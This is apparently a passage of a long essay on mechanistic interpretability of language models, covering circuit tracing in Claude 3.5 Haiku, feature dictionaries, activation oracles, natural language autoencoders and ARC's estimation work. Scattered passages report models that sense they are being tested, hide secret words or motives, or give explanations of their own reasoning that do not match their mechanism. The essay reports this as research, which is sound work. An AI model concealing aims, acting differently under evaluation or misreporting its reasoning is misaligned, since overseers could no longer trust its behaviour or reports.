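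The map back to the dense model is linear, which makes it hard for the bridge to do the computation itself, a problem Sutter and colleagues found with more flexible maps. So the experiments are decent evidence that the dense model uses information corresponding to those two entries, but they don't show that it processes the information in the same way. The researchers also chose both entries by hand and call the results preliminary.

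### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

Weight decomposition keeps the original model and rewrites its weights as a sum of simpler pieces. A small matrix shows the idea:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The semicolons separate the rows. If the input is (1, 1), the second piece gives (0, 0) because 1 − 1 = 0. The first piece alone produces the output, (4, 4). If the input is (1, −1), only the second piece contributes to the output. Each piece handles one of these inputs, although all four original weights are used for both. Decomposition methods, such as the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for pieces like these throughout a network.

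Gao considers such methods a promising alternative because they don't require a new model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim worry that the pieces may reflect the search procedure more than the model's own computation. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on decomposition reports the same problem with pruning in decomposition, because someone who can remove many pieces at once can choose ones whose effects cancel. The commenter's remedy is to test each explanation against the worst choice of pieces to remove.

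Existing models may also be more readable than the superposition hypothesis suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from a language model's ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into features. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) proposes training an existing model further to concentrate the circuit for a behaviour, a compromise that changes the original model but doesn't replace it.

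### Whether understanding a substitute is enough

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new models a downside that his team accepts because the circuits come out so clean. A sparse model and a dense one are different networks, so an explanation of the sparse model is at first only a hypothesis about the dense one. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms shows how hard it is to establish that two networks use the same algorithm, even for addition.

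Biologists learn about human genes from fruit flies because the two species inherited many of the same genes. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense transformers similarly share circuits. Tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict are mostly hard for a dense one too, and the agreement is about as close as between two dense models with different random seeds. This is weak evidence of shared circuits, since some tokens are hard for any predictor. Stronger evidence is that similarly capable dense models also fail on long nested lists, as expected from the sparse model's circuit, although they might fail for some other reason.

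A substitute can also give the right answers while leaving out steps that the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this for cross-layer transcoders, a widely used kind of readable replacement for a model's MLP layers. In a toy network with a known algorithm, the transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Suppose a model finds the city where someone works by first identifying the person's employer, while its substitute goes straight from the person to the city. The two would agree on every ordinary question, but if someone edited the original model's internal representation of the employer, its answer would change and the substitute would not predict the change.

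Someone who just needs a program that people understand could use the sparse model instead of the dense one, if it were good enough. But someone who wants a tested account of the algorithm that Llama 2 13B runs can rely on a substitute only where changes to it correctly predict the effects of matching changes to Llama 2. So far, researchers have shown that such predictions hold for two entries in a four-layer model. Gao and colleagues suggest extending this work by training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception, which would require far fewer resources than covering everything the dense model does.

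## Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic, Claude's developer, also explains a model through a more readable substitute, but adjusts the substitute to match the original exactly on one prompt (the text the model has to continue). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's parameter count.

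### How circuit tracing works

One of the prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer to a similar question.

To find out, the researchers needed units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces all the neurons in the model's MLP layers with features. Each feature takes its input from a token's state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The researchers trained the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages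 in which it is active. Labels in the Dallas example include "Texas" and "say a capital".

The researchers then fit the substitute to the prompt. They fix the attention patterns, the fractions that determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, at their values from Haiku's forward pass. They do the same with the numbers by which the model rescales each state. They also add an error term at every layer and token to make up the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as Haiku, but this isn't evidence that it works the same way, because the error terms would make the outputs match however inaccurate the transcoder was.

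With these parts fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation times a constant weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", and a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3. If an error term contributes −0.5, the total is 4.5, and "say Austin" activates if this exceeds its threshold. The researchers draw these contributions as the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, input tokens, error terms and likely outputs.

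Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program calculates how much each node influences the output along all paths and keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the total influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group related features by hand into what Cowan would call chunks. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph responds to Texas law and government, but they put it with the other Texas features because the distinction doesn't matter for this question.

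The simplified graph has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. To test whether Haiku itself uses the Texas step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the direct connection, it should still have answered "Austin".

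The method's results can also contradict what researchers expect. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out to show that Haiku doesn't plan ahead when it writes poetry. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. Haiku ended the next line with "rabbit", and when they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, activating the features for an unrelated word made Haiku end the line with that word 70 percent of the time. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the right features.

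### The sum 36 + 59

Haiku can add two-digit numbers in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could measure every feature on all of them. They plotted each feature's activations on a 100-by-100 grid, with one number along each axis. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to certain last digits appears as regularly spaced dots.

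For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A further path of intermediate precision also helps.

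The model needs lookup features because of a limit on what one feature can compute. A feature that reads the two numbers directly adds a contribution from each to a constant, and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose such a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it must also be active for at least one of that second pair. It therefore can't be active for every sum that equals 5 and for no others. To do that, the model first has to recognise particular pairs of numbers and then combine the results.

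Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of a group's activations in Haiku, which suppresses the group more strongly than setting them to zero.

| Features suppressed | Effect on Haiku |
| --- | --- |
| Number ending in 6 | Answers 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | Answers 91 |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | Spreads its answers over a range of about 5 |
| Rough size of either number | Weakens the size path but not the last-digit path |

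The tests support the division into two paths, because suppressing the features for either last digit left the size path mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The answer 98 keeps the right tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but it gave 91.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. Haiku does use a memorised table of one-digit sums, as the school method does, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the total instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues think the two differ because Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned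 to add through a separate process. If so, a model's fluent explanation of how it reached an answer is weak evidence about the mechanism it used.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active in many texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year of publication. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Reuse like this makes a model more compressible, because a person who understands the feature in one sum also learns something about how the model handles bibliographies and astronomical tables.

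Researchers have also described addition in language models in terms of circles, as in the modular-addition network. Ameisen and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models' representations of numbers track remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100, consistent with the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues see their own features as more and less precise versions of that method, but concede that these may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

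### What the graphs leave out

Addition is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the best cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experienced researcher may spot the key parts of a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic says the work takes a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

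The substitute is much less accurate without its error terms. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's only 50 percent of the time, but they had made the test harder by leaving out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. The transcoders' error in reproducing the MLP outputs, on a normalised scale where 0 is a perfect copy, was 11.5 percent for the research model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

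Nobody can read the error terms, and the graph doesn't show what causes them, so they can hide everything of interest. When the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Haiku refused it, but the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also omit why the model attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it had followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". The same omission would remove the central idea from the explanation of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, which is that the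 S-inhibition heads change where other heads attend. For the sentence about the trophy, a graph might show that information about the trophy reached the last token, but not why the model connected "it" with the trophy.

The graph also shows only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer about a person when only the name is familiar, a researcher has to know which inactive features to look for.

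Experiments on the original model can catch some of these problems, but they are a weaker test than they appear. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, and B activates C. Suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the experiment uses the same weights and fixed attention patterns as the graph, so only the effect on C and the output tests the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues also usually altered whole groups of features, and chose the range of layers where this had the largest effect.

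They also tested the graphs across 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. But when they disturbed the research model and its substitute in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later and then diverged widely. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features matter, but not a reliable way to predict the exact effect of a change. Lindsey and colleagues say that a search for dangerous mechanisms that found none would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

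### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph explains one token in one prompt. On another prompt, the attention patterns, error terms, and many of the active features differ. At two hours per graph, a researcher could study about 1,000 graphs in a working year, so the 10,000 two-digit sums alone would take a decade.

The transcoder also contains weights between features, and these weights are the same for every prompt. In principle, a person could read them as a wiring diagram of the whole substitute, but there are far too many. All features read from and write to the same token states, so nearly every feature has some connection to every feature in later layers. With 30 million features, there can be up to about 450 trillion connections. A large share of them have no effect because the two features are never active together, yet some of these are among the strongest connections.

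Ameisen and colleagues call this problem interference. They reduced it by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together, which made the lists of strongest connections much easier to interpret. But the weighting also hides cases where one feature always prevents another from becoming active, because those two are never active together.

The approach works better on a narrow task. When the researchers considered only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, most connections made sense. In the 18-layer model, most of the 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition fall into a few types, such as features for one of the numbers, lookup features and features for the sum. A person who learns the types has a rough idea of what thousands of features do.

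Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled many features when they looked only at ordinary text. For example, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, and the grids revealed the mistake. No grid lists every situation in which a model might refuse a request, so a wrong label for a refusal feature would be much harder to notice.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku continues with "during", and no feature was active on all 12. Larger transcoders missed less of the computation, but their features were narrower, which leaves people with more grouping to do by hand.

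### Dictionaries larger than the model

Researchers call a set of features extracted from a model a dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. One of these models has 12 billion, nearly as many as Llama 2 13B. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer of each model.

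Each feature needs at least two lists of numbers, one to detect it and one to write its effect. Llama 2 13B's states have 5,120 entries, so a dictionary of 262,144 features would need about 2.7 billion parameters per layer, or 107 billion for all 40 layers, about eight times as many as the model has. A cross-layer transcoder is larger because each feature has a separate output list for every layer it can affect. One with 30 million features, spread evenly over Llama 2 13B's layers, would have about 3.3 trillion parameters, roughly 250 times as many as the model.

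Google DeepMind (2025) says it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce Gemma Scope 2. That is more than 20 times the number of parameters in the five Gemma models it describes, which have about 44 billion in total. This ratio overstates the size of any one explanation, because the collection includes many alternative dictionaries for the same layers. However, it has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. McDougall and colleagues note that, without special optimisation, the computation these transcoders require grows with the square of the number of layers.

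An AI company can afford the computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take 3,844 hours on one H100 chip, or less than a day on 200 of them. Researchers elsewhere can produce attribution graphs for popular open models with the free software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

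The number of dictionary entries matters more to a human reader than the number of parameters. Someone who read one feature label per second, without sleep, would get through Haiku's 30 million features in 347 days, while Llama 2 13B's parameters would take 412 years at the same rate. But the labels don't explain how the features work together. Explaining one answer requires only the few hundred features active on each token, so dictionaries are useful for single prompts even though they fail Lillicrap and Kording's test of compactness for the whole model.

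### Structure above the level of features

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, hoped for a way around this problem in his 2023 essay "Interpretability Dreams". Features might form larger structures, as cells form organs. An anatomist can explain what the heart does without describing each of its cells. Researchers already knew of small examples in image models, such as families of curve detectors. The detectors in a family do the same thing at different angles, so someone who understands one largely understands the rest.

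Lindsey and colleagues found that most of Haiku's graphs begin with features for particular words, continue with more abstract ones and end with features that promote particular output words. The abstract features often work in several languages. For example, the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three resulting graphs share groups containing 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three languages, though only ten were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language. A person who understands the English circuit can therefore use some of that understanding for the French one.

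In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, argue more ambitiously that language models have something that functions like the workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. That theory holds that the brain does most of its processing unconsciously, in specialised parts, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that many parts share. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

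They look for this workspace with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to a token's state at one layer would change the final states at that token and later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final state at t′) / ∂(state at t)

Here t is the token whose state changes, and t′ is the same token or any later one. Multiplying a state by J and then by the model's final vocabulary table ranks the words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. If a change raises the score of "halfway" by 0.2 in almost every context, the average is close to 0.2. If it raises the score in half the contexts and lowers it equally in the others, the average is zero.

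In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count, but the lens found "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done" in its middle layers. In other examples, the lens picked up a protein's biological function from its raw sequence and a bug in code the model was reading.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that combine a few of these word directions. It works like a workspace only in the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the next token. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. The word directions also interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do,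 as expected if many circuits use them to share information.

The evidence is recent and comes mostly from Anthropic. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two neuroscientists who study the global workspace in humans. They discussed the work with one of Anthropic's researchers while Anthropic was still revising its paper, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore an informed review but not an independent replication.

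If the proposal is right, the J-space is the closest thing so far to one of Olah's organs. It summarises part of the model's state, which consists of thousands of numbers, in a few words that a person can read without a dictionary of 30 million features. But most of the model's features lie outside it, including whatever lets the model write fluently when the J-space is suppressed. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, although Gurnee and colleagues have extended it to some phrases. And a list of words doesn't show how the model arrived at them. If the lens showed "trophy" just before a model wrote "big", a person could reasonably guess that the model had linked "it" to the trophy, but would still have to find the circuit that made the link.

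## Explanations written and read by software

At one minute per feature, a person would need about 250 working years to label all 30 million features in Haiku's dictionary. Researchers therefore have language models write most labels, and they have begun training models to answer questions about another model's activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to do without a human reader. If software both finds and uses the explanation, it isn't obvious that anyone has comprehended the model.

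### Labels that a language model writes and grades

Automated labelling began with neurons. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI recorded the activations of neurons in GPT-2. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes, they showed GPT-4 the passages on which a neuron was most active, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the neuron. A model that sees only the description and a text then predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations are 0, 8, 0 and 4, a prediction of 0, 4, 0 and 2 gets a perfect score of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

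*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, later applied the method to features. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. The researchers also inspected 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts, so the automatic scores agreed with human judgement, at least on average.

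Predicting every token's activation is expensive. Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, can instead predict only whether a passage contains any token that activates the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that this change and the use of open models together cut the cost by a factor of about 150. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, including $45 on scoring. At that price, labelling Llama 2 13B's 552,960 neurons would cost about $51,000, and labelling 30 million features about $2.8 million.

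A high score can be misleading if the test is too easy. Suppose a feature responds only to French cities, and its label is "cities". If the test has 50 passages about French cities and 50 random ones, few of the random passages will mention any city, so the label will look nearly perfect. If the random passages are replaced with passages about Italian cities, the label will do no better than chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes harder passages like these, on which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. It also has two models from different developers test each other's descriptions rather than their own.

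A label can score well and still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that Bills and colleagues pointed out that their test can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that usually accompanies it. A label that describes the accompanying thing may fail on different data, as the first label for Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 did on the grid of sums. *SAGE* (2025) tries to catch more of these errors by having GPT-5 agents propose and test several explanations.

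Automated labelling gives a person a searchable index of a model's features. Someone who wants to know how the model refuses requests can start with the features labelled "refusal", but would still have to work out what the model does with them.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations from another model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was meant to explain. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds an activation v from the original model to the state h of each placeholder, scaling v to the same length as h:

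new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), the program stretches it to (0, 5), and the new state is (3, 9). The real lists have thousands of entries.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some asked about hidden instructions given to a chatbot, such as what tone to take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. The researchers could check the answers because they had the original texts. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only ten hours of computing time on an H100 chip.

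To test whether an oracle could find something that wasn't in the text, they used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it. The oracle had never seen activations from these models, yet it named the right word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method that didn't look inside the model did better than the oracle.

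The secret-word test matters because an oracle can often answer questions by reconstructing the text from the activations, and anyone who had the text could answer them without looking inside the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tried to discourage this by training oracles on questions about what a model would write next. Another language model chose questions that were hard to answer from the earlier text alone. The resulting oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, but still invented them often.

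Karvonen and colleagues could spot wrong answers because they knew the secret words. Someone using an oracle on an unfamiliar model can't check its answers this way, and the oracle will usually answer even when it has little evidence. One remedy is to ask several times, with some randomness in the answers, and keep an answer only if most attempts agree. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the secret-word task, 46.6 percent of answers were right. When they required at least eight of ten attempts to agree, 94.3 percent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained.

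Agreement among answers doesn't help if the oracle makes the same mistake every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and ten answers from such an oracle would share its blind spot. The wording of a question can also bias the answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" with the options in both orders and averages the results.

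### Translating activations into English and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two modified copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The other sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

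score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the rebuilt activation has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a score of 0.7 in a replication on the open model Qwen.

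Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to revisit the couplet about the carrot with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the English text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching edits, and used the second copy to turn both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Opus 4.6's activation, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the text captured something the model uses.

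But the same text quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the prompt. Errors about what the model plans or suspects are much harder to catch.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training cannot prevent such errors, because a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Suppose a conversation is about a woman's trip to Lisbon with her daughter. A description that mentions Lisbon and a son may be enough to pick out the right activation from thousands of others, although it is wrong about the child.

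*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this idea on 40 conversations, using a stand-in model to score true descriptions against rivals. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. Against fluent descriptions of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, it won only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that more training made the explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. The paper proposes a different training signal that reduces this problem.

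These tools give a person a readable claim about what the model represents at one point in a text. The general theme is usually more trustworthy than the details, but the person needs other evidence before relying on either.

### Explanations that no human reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect people to understand its explanations of neural networks. *Competing with sampling* argues that the networks generally contain mathematical structures too complex for a person to understand fully. ARC wants to write its explanations in a formal language, and accepts that they may be as long as the network's list of parameters and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would take the network and its explanation and estimate something useful, such as the probability of a catastrophic output. ARC calls this "full, algorithmic understanding" and contrasts it with the partial, human understanding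 that most interpretability researchers want.

ARC's best result so far, from Wu and colleagues, is for wide random networks, which are simple enough that the algorithm doesn't need a separate explanation.

A single neuron shows how an algorithm can estimate an average output without running the network. Suppose the neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, then replaces negative results with zero. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the sum is also normal, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A formula then gives the neuron's average output as 5 / √(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

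After the first layer, the activations no longer follow a normal distribution, and they depend on one another. Wu and colleagues therefore track higher-order statistics, called cumulants, in addition to the averages and how pairs of activations vary together. These cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs about n times less arithmetic than sampling to reach the same accuracy, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof ignores constant factors and applies only to fairly precise estimates and some activation functions. The measured advantage with four layers of 256 neurons was smaller. For rare outputs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. However,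 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithm often runs slower than sampling on a real computer, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for the hardware.

These statistics can fail on a trained network. Suppose three activations are each +1 or −1 equally often, but training has made their product always +1. Each averages zero and every pair is uncorrelated, so an algorithm that tracks only averages and pairwise correlations would treat them as independent. It would estimate that all three are −1 one time in eight, although this never happens. Tracking groups of three would fix this example, but a trained network might have a similar pattern among ten activations, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 280 quadrillion groups of ten.

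ARC therefore wants the explanation to identify which patterns matter. It hopes to build the explanation during training, partly because the structure of a finished network might be too well hidden to find. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, studying them after training would not show how the network works.

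So far this is mostly a plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Earlier experiments on small language models were also discouraging. Hilton (2025) reports in *Low probability estimation* that methods that analyzed the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than random sampling did, but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce those outputs.

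If ARC succeeded, someone could get a reliable estimate of how likely Llama 2 13B is to recommend a particular poison, even if the probability was too small to measure by testing. That would answer one of the hardest questions about the model, but the person might have no idea why the probability was so low.

### Whether delegation counts as comprehension

Some would say that a person who can get a reliable answer to any specific question about a model has all the understanding that matters. We usually accept that an engineer understands a bridge even if software calculated the forces in it. The engineer knows what to ask, what the answers mean and what to do about them. People understand large software systems in much the same way.

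Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where this worked well. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The English descriptions of its activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They could then study the problem directly, without relying on the descriptions.

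Šekrst and Geld take the opposing view that these tools bring back the problem they were supposed to solve. People wanted explanations because they couldn't tell what a model was doing, and now they have to trust a second model. If a modified copy of Llama 2 13B explained the original, a person would have two 13-billion-parameter networks they didn't comprehend.

Their objection is most convincing when nobody can check the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of the real conversations in the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test prompts more realistic reduced these signs, as they would expect if the model suspected a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only tracked how artificial a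 prompt looked would change in the same way. The experiments show that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it believes it is being tested.

ARC's approach has a similar problem. Its algorithm wouldn't always be able to verify the explanation it received and might have to use it unverified. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the whole procedure, including the part that writes the explanations, comes with a guarantee of accuracy. A person might be able to follow the proof of that guarantee without understanding any of the explanations. But ARC doesn't yet have such a guarantee for trained networks in general.

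I think delegation can still work, but the objection shows that it needs independent checks. People rely on thermometers without checking every reading because they have compared thermometers with one another and with known temperatures. Karvonen and colleagues could make a similar check with the secret words, and Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with about 17 billion sample runs. Nobody has a comparable check for what a model believes, or for the probability of an event too rare to appear in any feasible number of runs.

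An investigator also needs to know what to ask, even when the answers are reliable. Anthropic describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits in a modified version of Haiku, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the English descriptions, and in less than 3 percent without them.

How much a person learns also depends on the kind of answer. If an oracle's answer was that Llama 2 wrote "big" because it had linked "it" to the trophy, a person could understand that claim and test it by changing the relevant activations. If the test supported the claim, they would comprehend that part of the model, even though software had found the explanation. An estimate that Llama 2 writes "big" in 83 percent of such sentences could be just as reliable, but it wouldn't show how the model links "it"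 to the trophy.

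## The dispute over whether full human understanding is possible

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model a person could comprehend, with or without software. Dan Mossing of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that a human brain can never fully grasp a model. His colleague Leo Gao thinks the field should aim for full understanding anyway. The two positions are compatible if one person doesn't have to hold all of that understanding, and much of the dispute is about what would still count as full understanding.

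### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Gao gives two reasons for wanting more than partial explanations. One is that full understanding would help people choose between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that behaves well in tests may share its developers' aims, or it may be hiding other aims until it can act on them. Gao compares the problem to finding a fault in a program. A programmer can add commands that print values and slowly build up a picture that may be misleading. Using a debugger to stop the program and inspect its state often reveals many wrong assumptions at once.

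Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future models, which may be very different. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also hopes for the equivalent of a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

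Gao admits that nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but he doesn't think this holds the field back. AI developers have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of general intelligence, because they could measure improvements. He suggests similar measures for interpretability. For example, researchers could describe when each feature is active, replace the real activations with the ones these descriptions predict, and see whether the model still performs as well. They could also apply causal scrubbing to a circuit.

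According to Gao, every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can think of. He concludes that there is plenty of room for progress, but he also sees a problem with incentives, because a circuit that passes a stricter test than the last one may look no more impressive in a paper. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

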